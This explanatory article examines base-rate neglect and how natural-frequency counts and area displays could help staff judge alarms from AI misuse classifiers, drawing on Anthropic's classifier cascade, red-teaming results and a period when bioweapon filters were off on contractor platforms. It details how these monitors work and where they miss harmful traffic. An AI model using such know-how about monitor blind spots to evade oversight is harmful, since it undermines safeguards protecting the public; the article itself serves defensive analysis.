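# Do natural-frequency and area-based displays reduce base-rate neglect when safety staff read alarms from AI misuse classifiers?

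## What does a classifier's false-positive rate tell you about one alarm?

AI companies use misuse classifiers to automatically flag requests or exchanges that appear to seek harmful help from their models, such as help with making a biological weapon. Each flagged exchange is an alarm, whether the company then blocks it, reroutes it or sends it to a member of staff. Somebody has to judge whether the user wanted help making a pathogen or was revising for a biology exam, and whether the classifier deserves much trust.

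A classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless request in a thousand can still produce far more false alarms than true ones, because harmful requests are rare and harmless ones are numerous. A low false-positive rate therefore doesn't mean that any one alarm is likely to be right. Psychologists have studied how people go wrong on problems like this since the 1970s, often using medical tests as the example. Two of the remedies they have tried are plain counts in place of percentages and diagrams whose areas match the numbers. No published experiment appears to have tried either on staff who read misuse alarms, so any claim about those staff is an inference from studies of other people.

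### One million requests

Take a model that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which comes to about 1,000. (These figures are invented, and round to keep the arithmetic easy.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
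| All requests | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The terms that matter are all ratios of two numbers in this table:

- The base rate is the share of all exchanges reaching a given stage that are truly harmful: 100 of 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- Sensitivity is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags: about 1,000 of 999,900, or 0.1%. Medical writers often quote the other side of it, the specificity, which here is 99.9%.
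- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are truly harmful: 90 of about 1,090, or about 8%. Machine-learning papers call it precision.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, harmful and harmless together: about 0.11%.

So about one alarm in twelve is real. The false-positive rate is calculated along one row of the table, using only requests already known to be harmless. A reviewer looking at an alarm knows which column the request is in, but not which row.

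Bayes' theorem is the general form of the division that gave 8%. Call the true alarms *a* and the false alarms *c*. Then the PPV is *a*/(*a* + *c*), which is how Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, restates the theorem for a two-by-two table. To reach the textbook version, write each count as a product. Out of *N* requests, *N* × base rate are harmful, and the classifier flags a share of those equal to its sensitivity. The rest, *N* × (1 − base rate), are harmless, and the classifier flags a share of those equal to its false-positive rate. *N* appears in every term, so it cancels:

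$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

With the numbers above, that is 0.00009 divided by 0.00109, or about 8% again. The denominator is the flag rate. Textbook problems rarely supply it, as Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) point out in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, so the solver has to calculate it from the other three figures.

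In the odds form of the same theorem, an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 900, because the classifier flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 11.

### The same classifier on different traffic

Now leave the classifier alone and change only how common harmful requests are.

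| Base rate | True alarms per million requests | False alarms per million requests | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | about 1,000 | about 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | about 1,000 | about 0.09% |

The error rates are the same in every row, but an alarm is about as likely to be true as false in the top row and almost certainly false in the bottom row. The number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all the traffic is harmless in every row. The total number of alarms is therefore a poor guide to whether any one alarm is true. Between the second and third rows, the total falls by about 8%, while the PPV falls by a factor of about 90.

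Germany's public health institute used the same kind of comparison to explain rapid Covid tests, as described in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026). The test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. When 5 in 10,000 people had the virus, 2.0% of positive results were correct, compared with 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 had it.

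*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a closer precedent from computer security. It describes a hypothetical small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them from two attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false-positive rate and 70% sensitivity, 58% would still be real. The false-positive rate affects this share more than sensitivity does, and the same is true of the invented classifier. Perfect sensitivity would raise its PPV from 8% to only 9%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 47%.

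The same thing happened in practice at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where Welsh police scanned the faces of about 170,000 football fans for persons of interest. The software flagged 2,470 people, and 2,297 of those matches were wrong, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. The PPV was therefore 7%, even though the system wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd.

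The base rate also depends on the stage of the process, which is why its definition mentions one. Many systems are cascades, chains of classifiers or reviewers in which each stage sees only what the previous one passed on. If the invented classifier is the first stage, the second receives about 1,090 requests, of which 90 are harmful, so the base rate rises from 0.01% at the first stage to about 8% at the second.

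### Two ways to get it wrong

Base-rate neglect is giving the base rate too little weight when judging what an alarm means. A person who ignores the base rate completely treats harmful and harmless requests as equally common and compares only the rates at which the classifier flags them. In the running example, that person would put the probability that a flagged request is harmful at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.001), or 99.9%.

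The inverse fallacy is a different mistake. It confuses the chance that a harmful request is flagged with the chance that a flagged request is harmful. Someone who makes this mistake hears that the classifier flags 90% of harmful requests and concludes that a flagged request is 90% likely to be harmful. Hefter and colleagues describe the two errors as intertwined, and either one leaves the base rate out of the answer. They may still need different remedies. Showing the base rate in large type might help someone who underweights it, but it seems less likely to help someone who has misread which group the 90% describes.

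You can't always tell from an answer which error produced it. A person could also assume that if the classifier is wrong about 0.1% of harmless requests, then 0.1% of its alarms are wrong and 99.9% are right. That answer is within about a hundredth of a percentage point of the one that complete base-rate neglect gives.

The classic evidence for base-rate neglect comes from Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They gave two groups the same five personality sketches and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. One group believed the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other believed the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' theorem, the second group's odds should have been 5.44 times the first group's, whatever the sketch contained, so a man the first group put at 50% should have got about 84% from the second. The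 groups' average judgments were 50% and 55%.

These people did know how to use a base rate. When asked about a man without being given a description of him, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But when they read a sketch written to carry no information about the man's job, both groups answered 50%, so irrelevant detail was enough to make them ignore the base rate.

Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, asked physicians how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer if the base rate is 1%, the test's sensitivity is 80% and its false-positive rate is 9.6%. The correct answer is just under 8%, but about 95 of 100 physicians answered around 75%, according to an article from the Association for Psychological Science. Mandel calculates that complete base-rate neglect would produce an answer of 89%, and the inverse fallacy an answer of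 80%. Most of the physicians' answers were between 70% and 80%, so the inverse fallacy fits them better, although base-rate neglect is a common explanation.

Eddy's mammogram and the invented classifier have almost the same PPV. The classifier's false-positive rate is nearly a hundred times lower, but harmful requests are also a hundred times rarer than the cancers were, so the two differences nearly cancel out.

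An estimate that departs from the formula is not necessarily a mistake. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, notes that the psychologist Jonathan Koehler disputed in 1996 how universal base-rate neglect is. More relevant to alarms is Mandel's point that a person's starting estimate need not equal the base rate, because that person may know something about the particular case. The PPV of 8% applies when a reviewer knows only that the alarm went off. Reviewers should start from that figure, but the text of the exchange is further evidence and may justify an estimate far above or below it.

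### A name for two different numbers

The term "false-positive rate" is itself confusing because it has two common meanings. In *The right word*, a post about Covid testing, the biostatistician Lumley (2020) found it used for both the share of people without the disease who test positive and the share of positive results that are false. In the running example, the first is 0.1% and the second is about 92%, or about 900 times as high.

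Specialists also switch between the two meanings. Axelsson defines the false alarm rate as the chance of an alarm when there is no intrusion, but elsewhere uses "50% false alarm rate" for a system in which half the alarms are false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), a study of people sorting simulated security alarms, uses the second meaning and compares a 50% rate with an 86% rate. Under the first definition, an 86% rate would mean that the detector raised an alarm for 86% of events that were not intrusions.

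In September 2020 the British health secretary, Matt Hancock, claimed on the radio that a false-positive rate under 1% made it very unlikely that any given positive was false (Cuthbertson, 2020, *Coronavirus false positives*). He had left out the base rate. The broadcaster Julia Hartley-Brewer replied that at least 91% of cases must be false. Her figure used the base rate for people tested at random, but people who get tested because they have symptoms are more likely to be infected, so a larger share of their positive results are real.

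In the sections that follow, "false-positive rate" always means the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags.

### The example in percentages, counts and areas

A reviewer could receive the facts about the invented classifier in several forms. The usual one is percentages:

> 0.01% of requests are harmful. The classifier flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless requests. It has just flagged a request. What is the probability that the request is harmful?

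Natural frequencies are counts from one population, split step by step without rescaling, so that the base rate stays in the numbers:

> Of 1,000,000 requests, 100 are harmful. The classifier flags 90 of the harmful requests and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. How many of the flagged requests are harmful?

Not every count is a natural frequency. "90 of every 100 harmful requests and 1 of every 1,000 harmless requests" is equivalent to 90% and 0.1%. Each group has a separate total, so the reader can't see that one group is about 10,000 times the size of the other.

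An icon array can show the same counts in a grid, with one symbol per case, coloured by group. Scientific American prints one for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. It has a thousand dots, with one in dark blue for the true positive, ten in light blue for the false positives and 989 in grey.

In an area-proportional display, the area of each region matches the share of cases it represents. One example is the unit square, which is divided first by base rate and then by classifier result. *The Impact of Visualizing Nested Sets* (Böcherer-Linder and Eichler, 2017) discusses the unit square as a way to show which groups are subsets of others.

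The running example can be drawn as a square one metre on each side, which contains 1,000,000 square millimetres, one for each request. A vertical line separates the harmful requests, in a strip a tenth of a millimetre wide at the left edge, from the harmless requests to the right. Shading covers the flagged part of each region from the bottom up. It rises 900 millimetres in the harmful strip and one millimetre in the harmless region, where it runs almost the full width of the square. The shaded area forms a thin L, with 90 square millimetres in the upright and about 1,000 in the foot. The PPV is the upright's share of the L's total area.

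## What do staff who read misuse alarms know, and what is hidden from them?

The invented classifier came with a base rate, a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, so readers could calculate its PPV. Reviewers at an AI company probably know none of those three numbers for live traffic. They have the text of the exchange, some details of the account and perhaps a count of recent alarms. This list is an inference from how the systems work, because the published accounts report reviewers' conclusions but not what they saw on their screens.

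Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented example. It has published flag rates for its misuse classifiers and described what its staff did about some alarms. OpenAI's and Google's systems may have quite different rates, so Anthropic's figures illustrate the problem but are not an industry average.

### From a classifier to a person

No person takes part in raising an alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two automatic stages. The first is a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the model's internal activity while the model writes its answer. It needs almost no extra compute, so it screens every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a second classifier, which uses more compute and evaluates the answer together with the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this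 step to escalating a request to a manager. Only the second stage can block an exchange, so the designers could let the first stage flag generously. An earlier version of the cascade sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, and the version that Anthropic tried out in December 2025 sent about 5.5%.

What happens after an alarm depends on the product. The simplest response is to block the answer. With Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, an alarm instead sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this a fallback. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company changed course on telling users about such switches only after critics said it was quietly downgrading requests. Users can't complain about a downgrade they don't know about,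 so reviewers have no complaints to alert them to silent false alarms.

Some alarms reach people. An October 2024 plan on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (Anthropic, 2026) called for a cheap model to scan conversations after the fact, a stronger model to re-examine anything suspicious, and human reviewers to handle edge cases and situations that needed judgment. Current practice may differ.

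*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which one alarm led to a wider investigation. A biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Staff who reviewed the request noticed that the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier seemed to have blocked every related exchange, staff investigated and found a platform serving dozens of researchers from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities what it had found.

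The reviewers in that case relied on more than the text of one request. They also considered the institution and how the account reached the service. Before weighing such details, a reviewer should start from the PPV for the alarms that reach them.

The alarms that staff read may be a small and unusual selection. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a related system, which monitors the company's internal traffic for misbehaving AI agents. It filters out likely false positives and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. If misuse review has a similar filter, reviewers see far fewer alarms than the classifier raises, and a larger share of them should be real.

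### One published number and three unknowns

Cunningham and colleagues report that the Constitutional Classifiers Anthropic described in 2025 refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 exchanges per million. Their new cascade flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million, in a shadow deployment, where the classifier scored real traffic without affecting users.

A company can always calculate its flag rate by dividing the number of alarms by the number of exchanges. This rate is the denominator in Bayes' theorem, and it combines the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, but the company can't count any of those three directly.

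The flag rate sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If there are 500 alarms per million exchanges, at most 500 can be false. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 500 in a million, or 0.05%. It could be far lower if many of the alarms are real.

The PPV has no such useful limit. The following table holds the flag rate at 0.05%, assumes a sensitivity of 90%, and varies only the base rate.

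| Base rate | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 499.1 | 0.050% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 491 | 0.049% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 410 | 0.041% | 18% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 450 | 50 | 0.005% | 90% |

Every row is consistent with the published figure that the classifier flags 0.05% of traffic. From the first row to the third, the false-positive rate barely changes, but the PPV rises a hundredfold. Someone who knows only the published figure therefore can't tell whether an alarm is almost certainly false or almost certainly true.

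With a guess at the base rate, staff can estimate an upper limit on the PPV. True alarms can't outnumber harmful exchanges, so the PPV can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate. If 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, at most 10 of the 500 alarms are real, and the PPV is at most 2% however good the classifier is.

Engineers partly choose the flag rate, so it doesn't show on its own how much misuse there is. In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A stricter or looser threshold would have flagged a different number of the same conversations, so a fall in the flag rate from 0.38% to 0.05% needn't mean that anyone's behaviour changed.

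Anthropic also labels the number differently in its two accounts of the system. In the paper, 0.05% is a flag rate on production traffic. In Anthropic's post, it is a refusal rate "on harmless queries", measured over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two rates are nearly the same if almost every alarm is false, but if many alarms are real, the second label overstates how often the classifier flags harmless queries. Calling the figure a false-positive rate therefore assumes that almost every alarm is false, which a reviewer needs to check.

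### The harmful exchanges that nobody flagged

Sensitivity looks easier to measure, because a company can have people try to get harmful answers past its own classifier, a practice called red-teaming, and count how often they fail. In Anthropic's tests, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, which the company describes as blocking 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Red-teamers later spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new cascade and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

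These results are encouraging, but they cover only attacks that testers thought of. The sensitivity in Bayes' theorem is the share of harmful exchanges in live traffic that the classifier flags, and real users with harmful aims may ask for different things, in different ways, than testers did. Nobody can count the harmful exchanges the classifier misses, because they look like ordinary traffic in the records.

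The obvious remedy is to read some of the unflagged exchanges. Suppose a company picks 10,000 at random, experts read all of them, and they find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance of such a clean sample is

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}$$

That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. (Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) So at the usual 95% confidence level, the clean sample rules out only rates above 300 per million, which is three times the running example's base rate.

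The limit is consistent with classifiers of very different sensitivity. In the running example, 100 requests per million are harmful and the classifier misses 10 of them. A sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would contain none of the 10 about 90% of the time. If the classifier still caught 90 harmful requests per million but missed 300, its sensitivity would be 90 out of 390, or 23%, and the base rate would be almost four times as high. A sample of the same size would still contain no harmful requests about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the classifier misses no more than 10 per million, experts would have to read about 300,000 unflagged exchanges and find no harmful ones.

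The alarms would be identical in both cases, with 90 real ones among about 1,090. Reviewers who correctly judged every alarm would learn the PPV and the number of true alarms per million requests. They still couldn't separate the base rate from the sensitivity, because a common problem the classifier often misses can produce as many true alarms as a rare one it nearly always catches.

To count true and false alarms, a company needs only a set of alarms that experts have judged. The standard natural-frequency format and the unit square require the base rate, because both begin by dividing all traffic into harmful and harmless. A company that doesn't know the base rate would have to use an estimate or a range of estimates.

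Longer records would help with some of this, but they don't always exist. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, on the grounds that work towards a biological weapon may consist of requests that each look harmless. Some customers currently have agreements under which Anthropic retains nothing, so staff can't go back and read those exchanges.

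### Rereading 133 million exchanges

In 2026 Anthropic had to search a large amount of traffic that had produced no alarms. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges.

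Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report, along with the results of a search for harmful biological content. It had prompted a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read every message the contractors and other users had sent on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them and red-teaming exercises another 378, which left 62 from other sources.

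Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of the conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the same information could serve a harmful or a beneficial purpose.

The PPV of this search depends on what counts as a true alarm. It could be near 100% if any transcript containing dangerous biology counts, since red-teamers are supposed to produce those, but near zero if the person must be trying to cause harm, since staff confirmed no such cases among the 1,197 alarms.

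The low answer also depends on trusting what the red-teamers said. The Risk Report acknowledges in a footnote that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the contractors' employers, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts contained nothing concerning. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, that alone doesn't rule out about 35 in the full set that a reader would have found concerning, though that many seems unlikely.

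The search doesn't reveal the base rate either. Staff read only the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged, so they don't know how many harmful conversations it missed. Red-teaming must also have made dangerous content more common in this traffic than it is among ordinary users, while intent to use it may have been rarer. Sonnet 5 flagged about 9 transcripts per million exchanges, far below the 500 per million that the production cascade flags. This comparison is rough because the two systems had different instructions and read different traffic, and a transcript can contain several exchanges.

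Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A reviewer's alarm count covers only the traffic that reaches the classifier. The classifier was off on the contractor platforms during those eleven months, so the alarm count from them would have been zero whether or not misuse occurred.

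### What counts as a true alarm?

For some kinds of abuse, a company can check an alarm against confirmed cases. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from matching uploaded files to known abuse material. There is nothing comparable to match a virology question against, so someone has to decide whether it was harmful, and informed people may disagree.

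Fable 5's classifier makes this harder because its designers set it to flag requests they thought were probably fine. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It divides requests into clearly harmful, dual-use, a "safety margin" of very likely benign requests, and clearly benign. At launch, the classifier flagged even requests in the safety margin. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

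Suppose reviewers sort 100 of these alarms and find 2 clearly harmful requests, 38 dual-use ones and 60 from the safety margin (these numbers are also invented). The PPV is 2% if only the clearly harmful requests count and 40% if the dual-use ones count as well. Anthropic wants the classifier to fire on dual-use work, so 40% is the right figure by Anthropic's definition. A reviewer deciding whether to ban someone may care more about the 2%. Two reviewers could therefore give different answers without either neglecting the base rate.

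The boundary can also move quickly. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that, in its testing, reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology would now mostly go through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design would still trigger a fallback. The same cut would reduce the roughly 1,090 alarms in the running example to about 164. The PPV would rise from 8% to 55% if the classifier kept all 90 true alarms, but stay at 8% if true and false alarms fell by the same proportion. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, which suggests the PPV would rise, but the size of the rise can't be calculated from the 85% figure. Anyone who had learned from experience how often a biology alarm was worth pursuing would have had to relearn it.

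Even a full investigation may not settle what a user intended. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five biology cases in detail, but Anthropic states that it isn't claiming any of the scientists meant harm. In one case, a user had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The proposal concerned weakening a virus, and the classifier didn't block it. Two other cases involved venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or poisons, and the classifier let most of that work through by design. Whether these cases count as misses depends on the same disputed definition, so sensitivity is as uncertain as the PPV. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

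People also disagree about how much help an exchange must provide to be harmful. Anthropic estimated that the risk from the contractor gap was low, partly because most of the conversations were short. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that a single exchange could matter a great deal to someone stuck on only one step. On that view, a reviewer shouldn't dismiss an alarm just because the conversation was short.

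Appeals don't show what share of bans were mistaken, because people who believe they have a good case may be more likely to appeal, and some people with a good case won't bother. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of violations, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the bans that users appealed and 0.4% of all bans. The figures also don't separate biology from spam or fraud.

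A ban that isn't overturned doesn't confirm that the alarm was correct. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the researchers' accounts for getting around its regional restrictions. If the company counted past bans as true alarms, it would include these cases, although it never established that the researchers' biology work was harmful.

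## How much do natural frequencies help, and why?

A company that has estimated the base rate and wants its reviewers to take it into account can present the facts about its classifier in percentages or in natural frequencies. The information is the same, but in experiments people who read natural frequencies have found the right answer several times as often as people who read percentages. Most of those people were university students working on textbook problems that contained every number they needed, so the experiments show how well people use numbers that somebody else has supplied.

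### Sixty students and fifteen problems

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 15 problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. In the natural-frequency version of one problem, Eddy's mammogram problem, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and 95 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. Students then filled in "___ out of ___" to say how many women with a positive test have cancer.

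Each student solved every problem in two versions, a week apart, with no time limit. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the result from Bayes' theorem, exactly or rounded to a whole percentage point, and the student's written working showed a valid method, so a lucky guess didn't count. The researchers didn't penalize a slip in the final division, because they weren't testing arithmetic.

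The students solved 16% of the problems when the information was given in percentages and 46% when it was given in natural frequencies. They did better with natural frequencies on all 15 problems. One problem, about HIV testing, has almost the same numbers as the invented classifier: 100 infected people in 1,000,000, a test that detects all of them, and 1,000 false positives.

The wrong answers matter too, because a reviewer who thinks nearly every alarm is real will behave differently from one who thinks nearly every alarm is false. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage went through the students' working and found that a few faulty methods kept turning up. Applied to the invented classifier, they would give these answers:

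| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Divide true alarms by all alarms (correct) | about 8% |
| Give the sensitivity (the inverse fallacy) | 90% |
| Subtract the false-positive rate from the sensitivity | 89.9% |
| Give the base rate | 0.01% |
| Multiply the base rate by the sensitivity | 0.009% |

The answers near 90% ignore the base rate. Students used one of the two methods that produce them, sometimes with a small adjustment, in 30% of answers to problems in percentages and 13% of answers to problems in natural frequencies. By that count, natural frequencies cut these errors by more than half. The true totals could be higher in both formats, because the researchers couldn't identify the method behind 27% of answers in the percentage format and 20% in the natural-frequency format.

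Multiplying the base rate by the sensitivity gives the share of all requests that are both harmful and flagged. A reviewer who mistook that share for the PPV would underestimate the PPV and dismiss almost every alarm.

This mistake was common in a shorter version of the problems, which gave only the two numbers needed for the answer. For the invented classifier, those would be the roughly 1,090 requests flagged per 1,000,000 and the 90 per 1,000,000 that are both harmful and flagged. The short version would suit an AI company that doesn't know its base rate. Students solved 50% of the short problems in natural frequencies and 28% of those in percentages. But about a third of their answers to the short natural-frequency problems were equivalent or close to "90 out of 1,000,000", compared with only about 4% of answers to the full natural-frequency problems.

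The short wording leaves out that the 90 harmful requests are among the 1,090 flagged ones. "Of 1,090 flagged requests, 90 were harmful" would fix this. It also gives away the answer, which would be a fault in an experiment but not on a reviewer's screen.

### Why later estimates are lower

Success rates in later experiments have ranged from zero to 90%. In 2017, Jacobs and Michelle McDowell published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies statistically, to make sense of that spread. It covers 35 papers and 9,611 participants, and every paper compared natural frequencies with percentages or an equivalent format. *On the Significance of Information* (Jacobs, 2021) reprints the meta-analysis.

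McDowell and Jacobs recorded features of each experiment, such as how many problems people solved and whether they had a diagram. They then estimated the success rate in the simplest kind of experiment, in which each person solves one problem in one format with no diagram. The estimates were 4% for percentages (95% confidence interval 1% to 14%) and 24% for natural frequencies (13% to 40%). The odds of a correct answer were about seven times as high with natural frequencies.

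Both figures are well below those from the 1995 Salzburg experiment, but its design explains most of the difference. Its students saw both formats, which McDowell and Jacobs estimate adds 13 percentage points to the score for natural frequencies and takes about 1 point off the score for percentages. Practice adds about 1 point per extra problem with natural frequencies and half a point with percentages, and the students solved 14 extra problems in each format. The meta-analysis also counts university students as "experts", which adds another 7 points for natural frequencies and 3 for percentages. Strict marking makes little difference. Adding these effects gives a rough prediction of 56% for natural frequencies and 14% for percentages, compared with the 46% and 16% that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage observed.

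Other features of the experiments also affected scores. People who earned money for correct answers scored higher than those who didn't, by 23 points with natural frequencies and 11 points with percentages, though only two papers tested this. Scores were also unusually high on a puzzle about gemstones, perhaps because it used easy fractions such as a half and a third. Adding a diagram raised scores by 22 or 23 points in either format, more than any other change to how the problem looked.

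Even with all these features in the model, unexplained differences between studies made up about three-quarters of the variation in results. When a study's participants did unexpectedly well in one format, they usually did well in the other too. The advantage of natural frequencies is therefore better established than either success rate, and 24% is a poor forecast for any particular group. We can't tell from the 35 papers how reviewers would compare with people solving a single puzzle. Reviewers might do better because they see alarms every day and have a professional reason to get them right, or worse if they have only seconds for each alarm.

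### Counts that leave the base rate out

Psychologists call counts with a separate total for each group normalised frequencies. Here is the invented classifier in that form:

> Of every 1,000,000 requests, 100 are harmful. The classifier flags 900 of every 1,000 harmful requests and 1 of every 1,000 harmless requests. How many of the flagged requests are harmful?

A reader who treats these figures as natural frequencies will divide 900 by the total of 901 and conclude that 99.9% of alarms are real, which is the same answer that complete base-rate neglect gives.

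To get the right answer, the reader has to restore the base rate. Along with 1,000 harmful requests, the model would receive 9,999,000 harmless ones, and the classifier would flag 9,999 of those. The PPV is then 900 / (900 + 9,999), or about 8%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also tested whether describing a group instead of one person helps. They gave 15 students in Konstanz 72 problems each. Half the problems gave the chances for a single person ("the probability is 80% that she will get a positive mammography"), and the other half gave percentages of a group ("80% of women with breast cancer"). The students solved 66 of the 540 problems about individuals and 60 of the 540 about groups, so describing a group didn't help when each percentage still referred to a separate total.

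There is less direct evidence on normalised counts such as "900 of every 1,000", because only four comparisons in the meta-analysis used them. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reported high success rates with normalised counts in 1996. According to McDowell and Jacobs, Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez later objected that participants in that experiment could also have reached the correct answer, 2%, by a faulty division.

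The arithmetic alone is a good reason to keep normalised frequencies off a reviewer's screen. A designer could easily introduce them by accident, because "900 of 1,000" and "1 of 1,000" look tidier than "90 of 100" and "1,000 of 999,900".

### Fewer sums to do

Natural frequencies help partly because they leave less to calculate. With percentages, a reader has to subtract the base rate from 100%, multiply twice, add the results and divide. With natural frequencies, the reader adds 90 and 1,000 and divides 90 by the total.

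Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, varied how many steps a natural-frequency problem needed. The success rate fell from 55% with one step to 10% with four. Girotto and Gonzalez made a smaller change, replacing the number of false positives with the number of healthy people who tested negative. Readers then had to subtract, and the success rate fell from 53% to 35%. The equivalent for the invented classifier would be to report the 998,900 harmless requests it let through instead of the 1,000 it flagged.

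The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, though. The short problems need very little calculation in either format, yet the Salzburg students solved 50% of them in natural frequencies and only 28% in percentages. The gap is similar in the meta-analysis, where the short version raises the solution rate by 12 points to 36% for natural frequencies and by 11 points to 15% for percentages.

Percentages can also be easier to use when the question is different. Fenwick and colleagues describe experiments by Stegmüller and others, who asked for the chance that a woman both has breast cancer and tests positive. People did better with percentages than with natural frequencies in three of the five presentations. Those three already showed the percentage, whereas people using counts had to find two numbers and combine them.

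For rare events, percentages allow a shortcut that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call "quick-and-clean". If the sensitivity is high and false alarms far outnumber true ones, the PPV is roughly the base rate divided by the false-positive rate. For the invented classifier, that is 0.01% divided by 0.1%, or 10%, which is close to the correct 8%. The shortcut fails when true alarms are common. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it gives 100%, but the correct PPV is about 47%.

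### Two explanations

Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about what else makes natural frequencies easier. One explanation, ecological rationality, is that people reason well when information comes in a form that suits their minds. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people and remembers 8 who had both a disease and a symptom of it, and 95 who had the symptom without the disease. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only those two counts to estimate the chance of disease. She doesn't need to remember the base rate, because the counts already reflect it. According to this explanation, humans and other animals have always learned from experience in this way, whereas percentages became common only in the nineteenth century.

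The rival explanation, called nested sets, is that natural frequencies help because they make clear which groups are part of others. The 90 true alarms, for example, are part of both the 100 harmful requests and the 1,090 flagged requests. If this explanation is right, any format that makes those relations equally clear should help equally, even if it doesn't use counts.

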